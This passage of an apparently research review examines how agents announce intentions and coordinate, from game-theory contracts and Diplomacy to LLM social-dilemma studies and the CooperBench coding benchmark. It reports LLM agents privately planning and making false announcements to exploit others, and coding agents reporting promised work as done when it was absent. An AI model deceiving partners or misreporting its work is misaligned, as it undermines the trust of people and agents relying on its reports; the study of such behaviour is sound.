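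They illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Under their contract, a defector pays the other player 1.5 points, so the payments cancel out if both defect.

| Your score | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate, no contract** | −1 | −3 |
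| **Defect, no contract** | 0 | −2 |
| **Cooperate, with contract** | −1 | −1.5 |
| **Defect, with contract** | −1.5 | −2 |

With a payment of x, defecting against a cooperator scores −x and cooperating scores −1. Against a defector, cooperating scores −3 + x and defecting scores −2. Cooperating is therefore better in both cases when x is above 1. Both players want to sign because they expect to score −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

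Christoffersen and colleagues prove that when every agent sees the full state and the range of allowed contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, whatever state the game has reached. The proof also shows that the agent proposing the contract keeps all of the gain, since it offers the others just enough to accept. The result may not hold if two or more agents can propose contracts.

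They then trained two, four or eight agents in five simulated games. In one, slower cars approach a merge ahead of an ambulance, which loses 100 points for every step it is delayed, while each car loses only 1. The cars would lose by making way, so they would never agree to a plan that only told them to, but the ambulance can offer them some of its reward in return. Contracts raised the total reward well above what selfish agents earned without them. In the more complex games, an adapted training method matched or beat a central controller that chose every agent's actions, except in a two-agent game where the agents had enough space to avoid conflict anyway.

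In these simulations, the contract changes each agent's reward directly, so no agent can refuse to pay. The researchers also designed the possible contracts by hand for each game, such as one that sets a payment for each piece of rubbish cleared from a river. Real agents would need someone to verify their actions and collect the payments.

### Punishing broken agreements in Diplomacy

If nobody can enforce payments, agents can still punish those that break their word. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. They may negotiate before each turn and then all move at the same time, but the rules don't oblige them to keep their agreements.

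Pairs of agents simulated how different agreements might work out, then agreed on what they would do in the next turn. At first, the agreements were binding. Agents that could agree not to attack each other won up to 56% more often than silent ones, and agents that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often.

When agreements were no longer binding, agents that accepted them and then broke them when it suited them won almost three times as often as agents that always kept them. The researchers then gave the honest agents a tendency to retaliate, without training a new strategy. Once most agents retaliated, simple promise-breakers won less often than agents that kept their agreements. A promise-breaker that adapted to retaliation did best by breaking agreements very rarely.

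The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how retaliation can deter broken promises. A player that breaks a promise to cooperate gains 1 point now, scoring 0 instead of −1. If its partner then defects for good, the player loses 1 point in every later round. With a discount factor γ, those losses add up to γ/(1 − γ), which outweighs the gain if γ is above 1/2. Retaliation is therefore a weak deterrent when agents are unlikely to meet again, and it doesn't work if they can't tell who broke the promise.

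It did not fully protect the Diplomacy agents either. The adapted promise-breaker kept a slight advantage, and retaliating hurt the agents that did it, so a group that kept learning could gradually stop retaliating.

### Whether language models keep their announcements

Language models can announce their intentions in ordinary words without any special training. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested whether three of them then did what they had announced. Five agents played ten rounds of a game, and each round had four stages:

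1. Each agent privately stated the action it planned to take, what it would announce and how it might react to the others.
2. The agents made public announcements in turn, each seeing the ones before it.
3. Each agent saw all the announcements and chose its real action.
4. The agents saw everyone's actions and scores, and rated how far they trusted each other from 1 to 5. They saw their own ratings again when planning the next round.

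The study covered 126 conditions, each with 20 runs. In 18 of them, all five agents used the same model, and in the other 108, one or two agents used a different model from the rest. For groups with a single model, this is the share of announcements that agents did not keep:

| Game | Source of conflict | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's Dilemma** | Everyone splits the bill equally, so each gains by ordering an expensive meal | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
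| **El Farol Bar** | Going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| **Tragedy of the Commons** | A lake collapses if the total catch is too large | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| **Volunteer's Dilemma** | Someone must give up a point or everyone loses five | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| **Public Goods** | Everyone shares what each pays in | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| **Weakest Link** | Effort is costly, and the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

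The paper's results show rates from 0% for Claude to 98.6% for Llama, although its text describes this as the range of a single model. Each model's rate still varied a great deal between games. Llama's, for example, ranged from 10.1% to 98.6%, so testing a model on one game would be a poor way to predict its behavior in another.

Farrell and Rabin's tests explain part of this pattern. In Weakest Link, a player scores three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own. If everyone else puts in 5, the player does best by putting in 5 too. A player who plans to put in only 2 scores 2 even if the others put in 5, so it gains nothing by misleading them. Two of the three models broke the fewest announcements in this game. In the Diner's Dilemma, by contrast, an expensive meal is worth 5 points more to the person who orders it and adds only 1.2 points to that person's share of the bill, so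 a promise to order a cheap meal is not self-committing.

### Why breaking an announcement need not cause harm

In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of GPT agents and groups of Llama agents broke nearly all their announcements, but in opposite directions. The GPT agents announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones, which left everyone with 2 points. The Llama agents announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones, and averaged 2.99 out of the 3 points they could all earn together. Claude agents mostly announced expensive meals and ordered them, so they broke only about a quarter of their announcements but also averaged 2 points.

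An announcement that is always the opposite of the action is as informative as an honest one, if the listener knows to reverse it. The Llama agents don't seem to have learned to reverse each other's announcements. They gave each other an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5 while nearly all of them were cooperating.

Agents that become more honest don't always earn more. In the first round of Public Goods, GPT and Claude agents broke nearly all their announcements, but in the last round they broke only 5% and 8%, respectively. Between those rounds, Claude's average score rose from 5.00 to 6.07. GPT's fell from 5.12 to 5.03, close to the 5 points that players earn when nobody contributes, so the GPT agents had mostly learned to announce that they would contribute nothing and then do as they announced.

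Shi and colleagues also used the private plans to separate announcements that an agent had planned to break from those it decided to break later. Where agents broke the most announcements, more than 90% of the breaks were already in their private plans. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, only 4.5% of GPT's breaks were in its private plans.

These figures describe what the models wrote, which may not be what determined their actions, as the researchers acknowledge. The instructions may also have made planned breaks look more common, because asking each agent separately what it would do and what it would say suggests that the two might differ. Each agent saw its own plan again before the final choice, so it may sometimes have followed the plan only because the text was in front of it. A stricter test would hide the plan from some agents at that stage and compare their choices with the others'.

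### What happened in mixed groups

When one Llama agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four Claude agents and announced first, it averaged 0.02 points per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. With four GPT agents, the scores were 0.82 and 2.37. Shi and colleagues think that Llama treated announcements as commitments, while the other models treated them as nonbinding. On this view, Llama ordered a cheap meal when the others promised to, then helped pay for their expensive ones.

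The scores show how often this could have happened. If the four other agents always order expensive meals and Llama orders a cheap one in a share c of the rounds, Llama averages 2 − 3.8c and each of the others 2 + 1.2c. Both scores give c as about 0.52 with the Claude agents and about 0.31 with the GPT agents.

Misplaced trust explains these numbers poorly, and a simpler explanation is that Llama often orders a cheap meal whatever the other agents announce. In the study's full results, the Claude agents made false announcements only 14% of the time, so most of Llama's cheap orders with them must have come when they were honestly announcing expensive meals. The GPT agents made false announcements 79% of the time, yet Llama ordered cheap meals less often with them and lost less. In all-Llama groups, it also ordered cheap meals while the others were announcing expensive ones. But neither explanation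 accounts for why two Llama agents playing with three GPT agents averaged 4.38 points while the GPT agents averaged 1.53.

A gap in scores can arise without one agent exploiting another. The largest gap in the study came from the El Farol Bar, where a single Claude agent averaged 8.55 points and four Llama agents averaged 0.04. The Llama agents almost always stayed at home, which scores 0 whatever anyone else does, so the Claude agent could go to a quiet bar without lowering their scores.

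When Claude and GPT agents played the Diner's Dilemma together, both models' scores stayed at 2 throughout. At first, both falsely announced cheap meals about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, both openly announced expensive meals, and their trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4. They could predict each other well by then, but this didn't raise their scores.

### One-word announcements and false signals

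Announcements had a much larger effect on scores in an earlier experiment in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025). Four different language models played a stag hunt in which each scored 10 if all four hunted stag. Otherwise, the stag hunters scored 0 and the hare hunters 3. The models never chose stag without communication, but they chose it 96.7% of the time when each could broadcast one word before choosing. In groups made up of two pairs from the same model families, the rate rose from 52.2% to 100%.

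Agents have less reason to lie with these scores than with Aumann's. A hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by falsely announcing "stag". Agents also need less reassurance before hunting stag, because it is the better choice if there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will hunt stag too.

Madmoun and Lahlou also let agents communicate in a game where four players could pay tokens into a shared pot and then spend tokens to punish each other. When the game multiplied the pot by 1.6 before dividing it equally, a player got back 0.4 tokens for each one it paid in. Messages raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5. The researchers say that agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, a player got back the full token, so it lost nothing by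 contributing. Messages then raised contributions from 55% to 100% and payoffs from 457.9 to 480.

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, returned to the four-player stag hunt and added an agent that always announced "stag" and always hunted hare. Catching a stag takes all four players, so one such agent makes it impossible. The experiment tests how the other three respond. They hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% after one betrayal, and 38% by the fifth round.

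Many of them therefore kept hunting stag when they could have switched to hare for a guaranteed 3 points. Qwen and Llama usually kept hunting stag and averaged 0.45 points per round, while Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good and averaged 2.42. Switching protects an agent, but it would make the group's recovery harder if the betrayal had been an accident. When the false signaller hunted hare only half the time, the full group still cooperated in 12% of rounds.

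El Mir and colleagues also found that honest groups coordinated less reliably than the original result suggests. With the same four models and no false signaller, all four agents hunted stag in 77% of rounds. The new study ran each game for five rounds instead of the original three and set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

In another test, the researchers arranged four agents in a ring and let each see only its neighbours' messages. All four hunted stag in 5% of rounds when the researchers told them about this limit, and in 100% when they didn't. El Mir and colleagues suggest that agents became cautious once they knew they couldn't see some messages. However, the version that didn't mention the limit also left out the number of players, so some agents may not have realised that there was anyone besides their neighbours.

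### Whether talk steadies repeated play

An announcement may be more useful if it also makes an agent's later actions easier to predict. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) had four small language models (7 to 9 billion parameters each) play four two-player games of ten rounds each. It presented each game in six ways, such as a business deal or a team project. In half the runs, both agents sent a one-sentence message before each round.

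The agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and presentation, 71 became significantly steadier with messages and five became less steady. The average score also rose, by 0.4 to 1.04 points per agent per round depending on the game.

Most of this effect comes from two models, Qwen and Granite, which changed their action more than 90% of the time without messages. An agent that chose at random with fixed probabilities would switch at most half the time, so these two were alternating between their options almost every round. Messages largely stopped this. For the other two models, Gemma and Falcon, messages reduced switching by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points. Larger models may not alternate this way even without messages, in which case messages would reduce their switching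 less.

The study measured whether agents repeated their actions, not whether they did what they had announced. An agent that promised to cooperate but defected in every round would count as perfectly steady. Its partner could learn to predict its actions, but only by ignoring its messages.

Agents can also use messages to try to repair cooperation after it has failed. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents the result of an earlier round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent decided whether to apologise, saw whether the other had apologised, and then chose its next action. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its partner had exploited it, but kept defecting even when the partner cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both agents had cooperated.

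In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also offer to take on some of the other agent's penalty. When only one agent had defected and then offered compensation, both agents then cooperated if they ran GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not if they ran Claude or Mistral. The agents saw the adjusted penalties before choosing, but the transfer affected no later payoffs because the experiment ended after that choice.

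## Language-model agents announcing plans on shared work

Unlike the players in those games, two coding agents working on the same program for the same person have no reason to break a promise, because they share the goal of making the program work. But nobody has trained them together to use a message channel, so they start without the shared meaning that training gave the messages in Kim and colleagues' system.

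Language-model agents can announce their plans in ordinary language. An agent can say which file it will change, explain why, attach a condition or ask a question, and its partner can read the message even if it runs on another company's model. Training on text teaches a model what "I'll edit the login page first" means, but it may not teach the model to change its own plan after reading that sentence.

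### What CooperBench tests

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, the two agents each add one feature to the same program. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines of code. The researchers confirmed that the features are compatible by writing a joint solution for each group and checking that it passed every test. In 77% of the tasks, though, the reference code for one feature conflicts with that for the other, so the agents need to coordinate.

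Each agent works in its own copy of the repository, the collection of files that makes up the program. It sees only its own feature's description and can't see its partner's edits. Either agent can send a message at any time, and the other reads it before taking its next step. Once both agents finish, an automatic process merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes all of them.

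A merge conflict occurs when both agents have changed the same part of a file in different ways, and the merging software can't determine which version to keep. The evaluation then tries keeping both versions. If that fails, a small language model trained to resolve trivial conflicts tries to fix it, so a difference in indentation alone shouldn't make a pair fail.

Pairs running the two leading models succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. The counts for all five models give these success rates:

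| | One agent builds both | Two agents build one each |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 48% | 28% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 47% | 26% |
| **MiniMax-M2** | 36% | 14% |
| **Qwen3-Coder-30B** | 22% | 13% |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 6% | 5% |

In the revised paper, published in October, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three in ten for the agents. This suggests that agents could lose less when they split the work, though some loss might be unavoidable because a single agent knows both features from the start. Pairs running the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone, so weak coding doesn't explain the failures.

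On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each added agent brought another feature to build, part of this drop would occur even without coordination problems, because more features would have to succeed. Assuming features succeed independently and with equal probability, the two-agent rate implies that each succeeds about 83% of the time. Three features would then all succeed 57% of the time, and four 47%. The measured rates are 10 and 17 percentage points lower.

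### Fewer conflicts but no more successes

Khatua and colleagues also ran the tasks with messaging turned off. Four of the five models had significantly fewer merge conflicts when they could send messages, but none succeeded significantly more often. The success rates for GPT-5 at each stage of merging show where the benefit went:

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary merge** | 13.9% | 20.4% |
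| **After trying to keep both versions** | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| **After repair by the small model** | 27.9% | 27.9% |

Pairs of agents that exchanged messages did better than silent pairs when their changes had to merge without any repair. But silent pairs did just as well when conflicts were resolved by keeping both versions, so the messages had mainly prevented conflicts that a mechanical rule could fix. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating.

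Runs that opened with a plan had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the others, but the plan may not have caused the difference. All agents had instructions to share their approach early, so those that didn't open with a plan may have been worse at following instructions in general. Task difficulty is unlikely to explain the difference, which held at seven of eight difficulty levels.

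Conflict-free runs also contained about two plans per question, compared with 1.3 in runs with conflicts. Khatua and colleagues interpret the questions as a sign of trouble, since an agent that already suspects a conflict has more to ask about.

### Agreeing where to edit and agreeing what to build

One failed task came from Jinja, a library for filling in text templates. Jinja has a function that groups items by an attribute, such as users by city. The first agent had to add an option, `case_sensitive`, that controls whether "CA" and "ca" are grouped separately. The second had to add an option that reverses the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same few lines at the top of the function.

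The agents exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, almost entirely about line numbers and who would edit what, and they reached agreement on both. The first agent also mentioned that `case_sensitive` should be off by default, to match the way Jinja sorts items. The second agent put both options in its own copy to avoid a conflict, then reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. The first agent never corrected it, and the task failed.

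Khatua and colleagues call agreement on where to edit "spatial coordination" and agreement on what to build "semantic coordination." At the robots' crossing, "I am going" achieves both, because the other robot needs to know nothing else. An agent that announces "I will edit lines 1161 to 1230" tells its partner where it will work but almost nothing about what it will build. If the partner's code depends on those lines, the partner also needs to know the names, the default values and how the code handles errors.

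More detail would not have been enough in the Jinja task, because the second agent's message already included the wrong default. The first agent also needed to compare that message with its own instructions. Merging software can't make this comparison for the agents, because two pieces of code can merge without conflicting lines and still implement incompatible behavior.

### Why announced plans failed

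To find out why pairs fail, the researchers read through 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent ignored its partner's stated plan** | 42% | Both agents announced how their code would connect, but one then worked as if the other's code would not exist |
| **An agent broke a commitment** | 32% | An agent promised a check at lines 100–104 and reported it done, but the merged program didn't contain it |
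| **The agents communicated poorly** | 26% | One agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer |

With only 50 runs, each share could be off by about 13 percentage points, so the order of the causes is uncertain. But it seems clear that sending more announcements would address only a minority of the failures, because in most of them an agent had announced its plan before the problem arose.

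CooperBench suggests that agents ignore their partners' plans because companies train models that deal with the public to be wary of claims they can't verify. When two agents work in separate copies of a program, neither can verify what the other reports about its code. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and a simpler one is possible. The partner's message may be many steps old, while the agent sees the unchanged file every time it opens it.

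The broken commitments look more like mistakes than deceit. In one task, an agent promised to add two settings to a function and later marked both as done, but the merged code contained only one. Under joint intention theory, an agent must tell its partner when it drops a shared goal, but an agent that wrongly believes it has kept its promise won't know to do so.

### Announcements a partner can check

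Khatua and colleagues found three habits in successful runs that were largely absent from failed ones. Some pairs divided the work and both agents confirmed the division, so neither relied on a message its partner might have missed. Some pairs assigned exact line ranges to each agent. In other pairs, one agent proposed complete alternatives, stating what both agents would do under each, and its partner only had to pick one.

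The receiver can check an exact line range against its own edits without seeing its partner's code. A message such as "I have added the handler" gives it nothing to check. If the sender also included the new function's first line, with its name, options and default values, the receiver could at least compare that with what its own code expects. The researchers saw these habits only rarely, and rewriting the agents' instructions helped only marginally. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the researchers also recommend contract-like agreements between agents and regular checks on how well the code fits together.

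CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) tested one such agreement using GPT-5.5 agents that worked in sequence. The first agent built its feature and wrote a short program to check that the feature worked. The second started from the first agent's finished code and had to keep that check passing while it added its own feature.

On 14 closely linked pairs of features, the check raised successes from five to eight. All three gains came from pairs in which the second agent had previously broken the first agent's feature. On 14 other pairs without this problem, successes fell from nine to eight, and on a mixed set of ten they fell from five to four. Over all three sets, there were 20 successes with the check and 19 without it. The designers chose the check after studying failures on the first set, and they ran each test only once, so some of the gain there may be luck.

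Working in sequence made as much difference as the check. When agents worked at the same time on the first set, they solved two of the 14 pairs, or three with checks, while a single agent solved five. An agent that goes second can read the first agent's finished code instead of relying on a description of the first agent's plan, but it has to wait, like the followers in SeqComm.

In *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), software enforces the agreements. Agents that keep running into the same problem can propose a rule. One such rule requires a review with up-to-date test results for any change to an interface, the part of the code that other code relies on. Once a rule is approved, the software that runs the agents can hold back work that breaks it.

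Du and colleagues compared enforced rules with rules that agents could only read, using teams of Claude Opus 4.6 agents on ten software projects. Teams fully met 22.2% of the groups of requirements with enforced rules and 15.0% with readable ones. In another experiment, new agents running GPT-5.6 Terra took over rules that earlier agents had written. They passed 25.4% of the tests with no rules, 34.6% with readable rules and 41.2% with enforced ones, so reading the rules gave them more than half of the improvement that enforcement did.

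### Training language models to broadcast intentions

Designers can also train language-model agents to share intentions, as others have done with smaller networks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Collaborative Intelligence*, describe a framework called ReMALIS in which each agent i holds a private intention with four parts:

Iᵢ = (γᵢ, Σᵢ, πᵢ, δᵢ)

Here γᵢ is the agent's current goal and Σᵢ is a set of related sub-goals. The third part, πᵢ, gives the probability that each sub-goal comes next (elsewhere π stands for a policy), and δᵢ names the teammate the agent would like to handle each one. The agents then work as follows:

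1. Each agent broadcasts its intention at intervals.
2. A "propagation network" turns the broadcast into separate messages, so that each teammate hears about the goals that concern it.
3. The receiver uses a network with a memory of earlier messages to estimate the sender's intention.
4. If the agents' sub-tasks don't fit together, a feedback signal prompts the planning part of the system to revise them.

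Training adjusts the communication channel to increase a reward for coordination. This restores some of the learned, shared meaning that separately built agents lack.

Qiu and colleagues report that agents that fully shared their intentions aligned 91% of their sub-tasks on easy problems and 62% on hard ones, compared with 31% and 17% without communication. On hard problems, the time the agents needed to coordinate fell from 1,198 to 521 milliseconds.

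The effect on accuracy is less clear. According to the paper's text, removing intention propagation lowers accuracy by more than six percentage points, but in its results table, intention propagation scored 4.8 points above a single agent on traffic problems and 3.8 points above one on web tasks. In the traffic problems, the agents only have to predict whether traffic will be smooth, congested or jammed. Agents that produce one such answer together can't get in each other's way as two programmers can, so the result is weak evidence about shared work.

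ReMALIS also requires its agents to train together, and it doesn't provide for agents that join or leave partway through a task. By contrast, any two coding agents in CooperBench can start exchanging messages at once because they use ordinary language.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have since had several successors. In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) reran the whole benchmark with GPT-5.5, and CooperBench's *team harness ablation report* compared more ways of working together on 50 of the tasks. Du and colleagues later compared three arrangements on 47 tasks, all with Claude Opus 4.6. The success rates were:

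| | One agent | Two equal partners | Two agents with more structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5, 652 tasks** | 48% | 28% (messages only) | – |
| **GPT-5.5, 50 tasks** | 48% | 26% (messages only), 56% (shared code) | 62% (lead and member) |
| **GPT-5.5, full benchmark** | 56% | 51% (shared code) | 61% (lead and member) |
| **Claude Opus 4.6, 47 tasks** | 55% | 28% | 60% (*Relic*) |

When they could only exchange messages, pairs of GPT-5.5 agents still succeeded about half as often as a single agent, as did pairs of Claude Opus 4.6 agents. The gap nearly closed for GPT-5.5 when the agents could also fetch each other's code through Git, the standard software for tracking versions of a program, which let them see what their partner had actually written.

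The remaining gap depends on the software around the model. In another comparison on the 50 tasks, CooperBench used a different agent program, with which partners with shared code succeeded 42% of the time and a single agent 56%. Results varied between runs even with the same program. A single agent solved 24 tasks in one run and 27 in another, while partners with shared code solved 28 and then 25. Fifty tasks are too few to settle whether a single agent or partners with shared code do better, though the much lower score for messages alone is harder to attribute to chance.

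Pairs with a lead and a member did better than a single agent. The lead combines both agents' work into one program, and the two share a folder and a task list where each can claim a job. These pairs solved 31 of the 50 tasks, compared with 15 without the shared folder and 20 without the task list. Removing a formal system of requests and replies raised the number to 35, so there is no sign that more structured conversation helped. The task list is itself a kind of announcement, because it shows each agent which job the other has taken, and it stays in view after a message would have scrolled past.

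The lead still often fails to combine the code correctly. In 87% of the lead-and-member pairs' failures on the full benchmark, the combined code was too broken for the tests to start. The pairs also took longer than a single agent (a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds), so adding the second agent improved accuracy somewhat but saved no time. A single agent given more time to check its work might have improved as much.

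Du and colleagues report a larger lead for *Relic* on the full benchmark, with 79.1% success compared with 66.3% for a single agent. That comparison is between different models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and excludes 183 tasks that they judged faulty, such as one whose tests and instructions used different names for the same option. Many of these faults look real, but excluding the tasks removed 17 successes for *Relic* and 39 for a single agent. On the 616 tasks for which *Relic* had an official result, the success rates were 63.0% for *Relic*, 56.8% for a single agent and 63.5% for a lead and member.

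The comparison on 47 tasks is fairer because every arrangement used the same model. *Relic* solved 28 of them and a single agent solved 26, which is too close to show that two agents are better than one. The plain partners solved only 13, but *Relic*'s agents also reviewed each other's work and had to approve the same final version of the code, so the enforced rules can't be credited with the whole difference.

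Tests outside programming gave similar results. In *CoCoBench* (2026), language models plan for teams of two to four agents that carry out physical tasks. A shared message channel generally helped agents that planned separately, but they still did worse than a single planner that received every agent's observations. Pynadath and Tambe's theorem assumes full sharing and the best joint policy, whereas these agents had to decide what to send and how to use what they received.

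## Testing whether announcements improve coordination

The coding agents in CooperBench had fewer merge conflicts when they could send messages, but they completed no more tasks. Anyone who had measured only the conflicts would have judged the messages a success. A reviewer can avoid this mistake by checking four things in order:

1. The messages depend on what the sender plans to do.
2. Receivers act differently because of the messages.
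3. The team scores higher than one trained without messages.
4. The gain comes from the plan in the message, and not from something else that changed along with it.

### Messages that nobody uses

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) provides the terms for the first two checks. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to its observations or actions. It shows positive listening if some message from another agent makes it act differently than an empty message would. The paper's experiments showed that agents can learn to signal even when no other agent listens.

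Two agents played one-round games with partly conflicting interests. Each round had a new, random table of payoffs, which both agents could see. They took turns sending one symbol each, then acted at the same moment. Lowe and colleagues measured signalling by speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

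The result is zero if the message carries no information about the action. If an agent chooses each of two actions equally often, a message that always identifies the choice gives 0.69. Random messages gave less than 0.02, while the trained agents reached 0.20 with two actions and 0.54 with eight, so they seemed to be announcing their actions.

The researchers then trained new agents in the same way but replaced every message with a random symbol before it reached the receiver. They also tried leaving the message output untrained, and using a separate network to produce the messages:

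| | Consistency, 2 actions | Reward, 2 actions | Consistency, 8 actions | Reward, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal messages** | 0.20 | 1.43 | 0.54 | 1.12 |
| **Scrambled messages** | 0.20 | 1.42 | 0.60 | 1.13 |
| **Untrained message output** | 0.17 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 1.07 |
| **Separate message network** | 0.03 | 1.41 | 0.02 | 1.12 |

Scrambling the messages made no clear difference to either measure, so the agents had not learned to signal because it helped them. The signals were a side effect of using one network to choose both actions and messages. The network's layers learn to sort situations by which action it will take, and a message output attached to those layers reflects that sorting even without training. When a separate network produced the messages, the signalling almost disappeared and the reward stayed about the same.

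The messages were also redundant. Another network, trained to predict an agent's action, did almost as well without the message as with it, because it could already predict the action from the payoffs.

Vyaltsev and colleagues report a related failure in their corridor. During training, they usually replace an agent's tentative action with the one an expert would choose. When they phased this out, the agents still exchanged the scores that determine their actions, but only 50.1% of their joint actions were valid, no better than chance. This is probably because the messages in training then contained only the other agent's random guesses. Those guesses were unrelated to the expert's choice, so learning to use them did not improve the network's choices.

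### Checking that receivers listen

The direct test of listening is to change the message while keeping everything else the same. Lowe and colleagues call their measure the causal influence of communication. In one situation, the tester gives the receiver each possible message m and records its action probabilities p(a | m). The influence is then

Σ p(m) p(a | m) log [ p(a | m) / p(a) ]

where p(m) is the sender's probability of sending m, and p(a) is the receiver's probability of action a averaged over the messages. The tester repeats this in many situations and takes the mean. At the crossing, suppose robot 1 announces "go" half the time. If robot 2 always does the opposite, the influence is one bit, and if robot 2 ignores the announcement, it is zero. In the random-payoff games, the influence was within 2% of its no-effect value in 89.3% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with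 eight.

Observing ordinary play can hide real communication or suggest communication where there is none. Suppose a receiver always gives the best reply to an announced action, but the payoffs change at random from game to game. Each action is then the best reply equally often after every message, so over many games the receiver's actions look unrelated to the messages even though it is following them. Conversely, two agents that see the same obstacle may both react to it, and one agent's message will then predict the other's action even if the other ignores the message.

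This second problem affects *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which estimates listening by how well a classifier can predict an agent's actions from the messages that agent receives. Larger vocabularies and more bandwidth generally improved the predictions. The agents may have been listening more, or the larger messages may only have described their shared surroundings in more detail.

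Many researchers test whether messages help by blanking them after training and seeing whether the score drops. Lowe and colleagues warn that the score may drop even if the messages contained nothing useful, because the network may fail on unfamiliar input. They recommend measuring how much communication helps the team by training agents from scratch with and without it. Agents trained without a channel may settle on a convention that works just as well.

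### A worked case with two agents and two goals

Brennen Hill and two colleagues report a very large gain from announced plans in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*. Two agents start at random places on a grid and have 200 steps to reach two goals, one each. They see only what is within two cells of them. In one version, each agent simulates its next three steps and compresses them into a message of eight symbols. In another, the agents send a single bit and learn for themselves what it should mean. These are the success rates:

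| | 10 × 10 grid | 15 × 15 grid |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages summarising a simulated plan** | 99.9% | 96.5% |
| **Freely learned messages** | 30.8% | 12.2% |
| **No messages** | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Hill and colleagues conclude that agents coordinate better when designers base the agents' messages on a predictive model. The four checks show how much of this conclusion the experiment supports.

The plan messages probably pass the first check, since the agents compute them from the simulated steps, but a network can learn to send nearly the same symbols whatever its input.

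The evidence that agents listen to messages comes only from the freely learned ones. In an easier setting, where the agents saw the whole of a 6 × 6 grid, one agent moved up 13.5% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5% after a 1. But both agents could see the goals, so this difference could arise even if the receiver ignored the message. When the researchers replaced every message with 0, success fell only from 89.4% to 88.6%. If they had run 1,000 test episodes for each figure, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 percentage points, so a drop of 0.8 points could easily be chance. With a limited view, success fell from 31.9% to 30.3%. Hill and colleagues take these drops as confirmation that the agents use the messages, but drops this small would also be expected if the agents barely used them. The researchers did not run this replacement test on the plan messages.

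On the third check, the gap in scores is very large, but the 0% baseline seems to reflect failed training more than a task that needs messages. If agents see a square area around them, an agent on the 10 × 10 grid can see every cell within 20 steps by walking a loop two cells in from the edge. Two silent agents could each walk this loop, stop at the first free goal and move on if the other got there first. They would nearly always finish in time. In about one starting position in 15, each agent can see a different goal before it moves, and the silent agents apparently failed in those cases too. The 6 × 6 results also support this explanation, since agents that received only zeros still succeeded 30.3% of the time.

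The fourth check is the hardest to pass here because the content and size of the messages changed together. Eight symbols with eight possible values each make 24 bits, compared with one bit for the freely learned messages. Hill and colleagues also tried larger free messages, up to four symbols with 100 values each (about 27 bits), but agents reached a success rate above 1% only when free messages had one symbol with two or three values.

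This makes it unlikely that the one-bit limit alone made the free messages less effective, but it only partly answers the objection. The plan agents easily learned to use 24 bits, so large messages can be learned in this task. But those agents also had a more elaborate network for producing messages, with attention over the simulated steps and a separate output for each symbol. A fairer comparison would use the same network and 24 bits to compress the agent's present situation instead of its simulated future.

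### Controls that separate the causes

Each of these controls tests a different explanation for a gain:

| Control | What the reviewer does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal message size** | Gives the rival method the same number of bits | The messages were simply larger |
| **Shuffled messages** | Delivers real messages from other agents or episodes | Any message would have helped |
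| **Private forecasts** | Lets agents simulate their plans but not send them | Foresight helped, not sharing |
| **Random speaking order** | Redraws who announces first | The choice of leader mattered |
| **Unfamiliar partners** | Pairs agents from separate training runs | The agents had learned each other's habits |
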